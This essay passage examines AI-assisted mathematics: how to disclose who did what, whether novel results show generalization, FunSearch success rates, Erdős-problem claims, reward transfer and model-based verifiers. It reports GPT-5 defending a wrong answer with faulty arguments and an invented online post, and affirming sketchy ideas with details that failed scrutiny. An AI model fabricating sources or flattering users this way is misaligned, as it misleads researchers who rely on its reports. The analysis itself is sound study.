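### Ways to disclose who did what

The paper on Anthropic's August zeta function result lists Claude (2026) as its author, and its short statement of roles credits the model with the argument and its verification. According to the statement, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. An appendix describes the discovery. The Leiden Declaration would reject a model as author, but the paper addresses part of the declaration's concern by naming people who are responsible for communicating the result.

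The mathematician Johannes Schmitt used a finer division, labeling each paragraph of a paper as written by a human or AI. The labels help readers decide which paragraphs to check with particular care. They are less useful for tracing ideas, since a person and a model can each write up the other's ideas. They also fit poorly with text like OpenAI's 11/12 manuscript, which a model drafted and people edited.

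*From Formulation to Articulation* instead recommends listing the main components that AI helped to develop. Davis's requests to DeepMind suggest another kind of disclosure, a record of attempts, settings, computing and human time. The table applies these four approaches to the Riemann proof and adds a fifth, complete logs.

| Form of disclosure | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
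| Statement of roles | Who set the direction and who developed the argument | Who first suggested a chain of theta lifts |
| Labels on paragraphs | Who wrote each part of a future paper | Who had the ideas in each part |
| List of components | The origin of the toy setting, the chain and its length | Failed attempts and the cost of the search |
| Record of the run | The model version, harness, computing and hours of human work | Which step was decisive |
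| Complete dated logs | The order in which ideas appeared | Ideas from training data or from conversations elsewhere |

The most useful minimum disclosure for working out what led to a proof would be a list of components and a record of the run. The list would identify the important ideas, and the record would show how much searching it took to find them. Companies may not want to publish complete logs, which can contain private conversations or commercial secrets, but they could let independent mathematicians inspect them.

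These disclosures still rely on people to be honest, and *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that researchers may hide AI assistance if it reduces the credit they receive. An employee of an AI company may instead be tempted to play down human help. Dated logs would make both kinds of misreporting easier to detect.

A rerun would provide stronger evidence than any statement about credit. Researchers could give the same version of Claude the mathematics available on 6 October, then compare runs with and without Alpöge's direction. The copy would have to date from before 20 November and have no access to later work, because newer models may learn the published proof during training. Anthropic would therefore have to preserve that version, its harness and the original prompts.

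## Whether dependence on scaffolding undercuts claims of generalization

People often argue that if a discovery is new, it was not in the training data, so the model behind it must have generalized. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind made the first half of this argument when FunSearch came out in 2023, saying that the cap set result wasn't in the training data because nobody had known it. Each step needs its own evidence, and even showing that a result is new has proved surprisingly hard.

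### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 found in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he was amplifying a more careful post by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had described the ten as "listed as open". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

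GPT-5 did more than simply scrape the answers off the internet, which is how Olson (2025) described its work in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the searches first-hand. For one problem, the solution was in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. For another, it was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. A third problem asked for an infinite graph of a certain kind in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. The paper GPT-5 found showed how to pick nearly m points that split into two sets, neither with any links within it. GPT-5 noticed, unprompted, that the larger set has the size Erdős wanted. This small piece of reasoning is good evidence that the model understood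 what it read, but not that it could have solved the problems without the papers.

In those searches, people had asked GPT-5 to look for existing work. When a model produces a proof without a source, it is harder to know where the proof came from. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first defended a wrong answer with a series of faulty arguments and an invented online post. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, and they then found a construction that matched the bound exactly. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. The false starts look like a search for an idea, but GPT-5 may have recalled the result, and we can't tell which from the conversation.

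Later claims about Erdős problems ran into the same trouble. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that a model had autonomously solved Problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures marked as open on Bloom's site and addressed 13 of them. In a revision of the paper, they reclassified one new solution as a rediscovery, which left five new solutions. By August, Quanta Magazine put the number at four.

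*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, uses data from a community wiki up to June 2026. The wiki listed 57 Erdős problems on which AI had worked without significant human involvement and for which nobody had found comparable literature. It listed 24 more for which somebody later found such literature. On these figures, about 30% of the results that seemed new had precedents in the literature. The estimate is rough because the wiki's categories overlap and include partial and incorrect solutions. It may also be too low, since someone could still find earlier solutions to some of the 57.

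A proof checker can't show that a theorem is new, because old theorems compile too. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers the obvious automatic test of calling a theorem new if it is absent from Lean's main library. This test accepts trivial theorems that nobody bothered to add and published theorems that nobody has yet written in Lean.

A result can also be new because nobody had seriously tried to get it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the problems they addressed had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Adamczewski says the same is likely true of most of the integer-sequence conjectures in OEIS Open. One prolific mathematician proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% the encyclopedia entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Solving such a conjecture adds to knowledge, but its having been open is little evidence of how hard it was.

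### New results from familiar parts

Even if a result is new, the training data may have contained everything needed to obtain it. A problem can be new without differing in kind from those in the training data. For example, the product of two 20-digit numbers is almost certainly new, but nobody would say that a calculator generalized by computing it.

Much of what models have contributed to mathematics combines known techniques. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* says that the systems are still mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature. Google's *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) presents a similar tendency as a strength. It says that models excel at finding analogies between fields and at retrieving obscure theorems that close a gap in a proof. In one case, Gemini restated an open question about a finite set of vectors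 as a question about spreading a continuous distribution over a sphere, where other theorems apply.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) tried to sort the contents of OpenAI's October manuscripts by novelty. For 38 of the 372 families of results, an AI reader picked out the main devices in the argument and compared them with the literature. It classified some as new, including one in the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. It classified others as established methods in new settings, such as a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points that appears in an argument about Thompson's group F, an object in algebra. Xie found no new foundational theory. These verdicts are provisional, since the searches were incomplete and the families were chosen for their fame, but they suggest that the release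 contains more than rearranged textbook material.

Recombining known tools can still be generalization. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to that problem, and Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". A model that uses a tool from one field to solve a problem in a distant one has done something its training examples did not spell out. How far it generalized depends on how distant the two fields are, and nobody has a good way to measure that distance.

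*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) sets a stricter standard for generalization. It argues that every known system that searches and scores works in a space whose type the problem statement fixed in advance, and that more computing explores that space more thoroughly but never adds a new category of object to it. The author calls this an empirical bet, which would fail as soon as a system proposed a new category that later proved fruitful. The argument is a good reason to credit people with choosing the space. But requiring a new category is too strict a test of generalization, because most published human mathematics would fail it too.

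### One winning program in five million

Even if a result is new and far from anything in the training data, the search may deserve the credit instead of the model. FunSearch allows a rough calculation of how good the model's individual proposals were. Two of its five runs found the full admissible set I(15,10), and each run covered about 2.5 million programs. Suppose that the programs were independent and that each had the same probability p of producing the full set. Then

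1 − (1 − p)^2,500,000 = 2/5,

which gives p ≈ 0.0000002, or roughly one winning program in five million. Two successes in five runs are compatible with a wide range of rates. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 46 million to one in 1.3 million.

This figure gives a sense of scale, but the assumption behind it doesn't hold when programs evolve. At the start of a run, the prompt contains a function that treats every candidate alike, and the chance that the model's next program wins is close to zero. Late in a good run, the prompt contains two programs that almost fill the set, and a small change may be enough. One in five million is an average over these situations, so it doesn't give the chance of success in either. Programs in the same run also descend from one another, so the experiment provides five independent observations rather than 12.5 million.

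The average also understates how often the model was useful. If a full set takes 20 successive improvements, the loop keeps each one, and a successful run takes 2.5 million calls, then the model produces a needed improvement about once in 125,000 calls. That is 40 times as often as it seems to produce a full set.

The variant without evolution fits the independence assumption better, because every call used the same prompt. None of its five runs succeeded. If they also covered 12.5 million programs in total, we can be 95% confident that a single call succeeds at most about once in four million tries. That limit alone is too loose to show that evolution raised the success rate. The smaller sets this variant found are better evidence that it did.

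Despite this low success rate, the control with random mutations shows that Codey was not just guessing. The control generated more than 50 million programs and never found the full set. At Codey's rate of one success in five million programs, it should have found the set about ten times, and the chance of never finding it would have been less than one in 20,000. This calculation again treats programs as independent, but the control's early plateau supports the same conclusion without that assumption. Nobody can estimate how many times better Codey's proposals were than these random mutations, because the true success rate for the mutations may be zero.

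A model trained on code would probably beat random edits on almost any programming task, so this is a low bar. FunSearch showed that the skill carried over to a mathematical object few programmers have encountered, which is a modest kind of generalization. It would be of little use to someone who had no evaluator and asked the model once for a winning program.

### Better than chance, or reliable

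"The model generalizes" can mean that its proposals on unfamiliar problems are better than chance, or that it reliably solves such problems. These two claims require very different evidence.

| | Better than chance | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same loop, verifier and budget without the model | Success rates of people on the same problems |
| Problems | Even one, if nothing close to it was in the training data | Many, which someone chose in advance |
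| Attempts | Any number, if the control gets as many | One or a few per problem |
| Choice of answer | A verifier may choose | The model must choose |
| Failures | Counted for the model and the control | Counted for every problem |

One scaffolded success may be enough to show that a model beats chance, if the control fails often enough, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable. To be 95% confident that a model solves at least nine in ten problems of some kind, researchers would need something like 29 successes in 29 attempts. Dependence on scaffolding therefore removes a reason to believe that the model is reliable without showing that it is unreliable, because researchers can't tell from a verified answer how many calls to the model it took.

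Most published figures on open problems fall well short of showing reliability. According to Quanta Magazine, a DeepMind agent autonomously solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *From Solvers to Research* points out that Feng and colleagues' 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions they found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

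OpenAI's October release is more informative than FunSearch about the quality of single attempts. According to the survey, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and selected from the outputs to build its 372 families. That is a ratio of 9%, but a family can contain several claims, and most of the manuscripts have no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because they shared a sign error. By OpenAI's own account, the great majority of results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each. If that is right, these proofs did not come from millions of quick guesses, and a model that often finds a publishable proof in three hours is much closer to reliable than Codey was.

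Open problems are also a harsh test, since no mathematician solves them reliably either. A fairer test uses questions that mathematicians have answered but not yet published. First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. Together, the models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help. That is impressive, but it doesn't give the success rate of any one system.

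Scaffolding and prompts can make a system look less reliable than it is, as well as more. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. If having an ability means reliably succeeding when trying, a low score from a prompt that discourages effort is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability.

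### When scaffolding is part of how people use the model

Engineers who credit the whole system would reply that a result is worth the same however many attempts the model needed. They are right where a cheap and sound verifier exists. If a model is right once in a thousand calls and each call costs one cent, a correct answer costs about $11 on average when a program can check each answer for a tenth of a cent. It costs about $100,000 when each check takes an hour from an expert who charges $100 an hour. With the same model, only the system with the cheap check is worth using.

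A system like this generalizes in the sense that it can work on unfamiliar problems if people can write a scoring function for them. Success on such problems is weak evidence of how well it would do on the many tasks for which nobody can write one, such as deciding which question is worth studying, advising on a policy whose effects take years to appear, or judging whether a definition is fruitful.

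In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Gowers reports that GPT-5 solved some of his well-defined subproblems in seconds. When he gave it open-ended questions or sketchy ideas, it tended to respond that the ideas worked and to supply details that did not hold up under close scrutiny. This is one mathematician's experience with a model from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between the two kinds of task may have narrowed.

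### Whether training on checkable problems carries over

A model trained on problems with verifiers might apply what it learns to tasks without them. If so, success in mathematics would be evidence about a much wider range of work.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same method on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without access to the correct answer. The last two columns of the table show how often, as a percentage, another language model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response in open-ended conversation.

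| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked mathematics carried over well to code, although the training problems contained almost no programming. It carried over only partly to conversation. On AlpacaEval 2 it produced 45% of the gain that conversation training did, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from many subjects, scored about the same (30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard).

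Replacing the rule with a reward model on the same mathematics problems raised the conversation scores by only a few points (third row of the table), so the rule was not the main obstacle. The models needed open-ended prompts as well as a reward that scored good responses to them highly.

Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained only on conversation did almost as well in mathematics and code as the one trained on checked mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may encode some information about what correct reasoning looks like. Reasoning skill can therefore come from training without checkable problems, which weakens the case for giving the verifier special credit for it.

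These results come from single replies by models with about four billion parameters (a few billion more in one check). A preference score measures whether a judge likes a response, not whether its advice is sound. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier model that proves theorems would also choose good research problems, though it does show that one can't assume full transfer.

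*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, reaches a compatible view. Checkable rewards work well where outside checking is available but usually capture a narrow notion of quality, so training on human preferences remains necessary for subjective tasks. Some researchers have tried to extend checkable rewards to those tasks. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes earlier methods that compare a response with a reference text, either fixed in advance or chosen as the best of several model drafts. But a response can differ from the reference and still be better, so this comparison lacks the soundness that makes a proof checker useful.

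### Verifiers that are themselves models

A language model that judges other models' answers is a middle ground between a proof checker and no checker at all. It can read an argument in ordinary language and needs no formal score, so scaffolding can be used on many more tasks. But the judge learned its standards from training data, so it has to generalize too.

Feng and colleagues used a model in this role, to filter Gemini's answers to the 700 Erdős conjectures before human experts looked at them. The experts graded 200 answers that passed the filter. Of these, 68.5% were flawed, and only 13 (6.5%) were correct in a meaningful sense. The filter was still useful because it spared the experts from checking most of the 700, but a system that published every answer the filter accepted would have been wrong most of the time.

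A judge's approvals can become less reliable on hard problems even if the judge stays just as accurate. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the solver's answers are correct, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If the solver moves to unfamiliar problems and only 1% of its answers are correct, that share drops to about 8%. A judge that looks dependable on familiar problems can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on the problems where a discovery would matter most.

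A stricter judge helps, but related models can share an error that more votes won't remove, as NVIDIA's olympiad panel showed. A human expert or a proof checker might catch it. Price passes a solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot for checking, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. He says he can't verify the final result, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can.

A scaffolded success comes closest to showing reliability when the model judges its own answers and someone outside the system then grades every answer it accepted. For tasks where no outsider can grade the answers, researchers could instead record the system's answers to questions that time will settle, such as the outcome of a long clinical trial, and grade all of them when the results come in.
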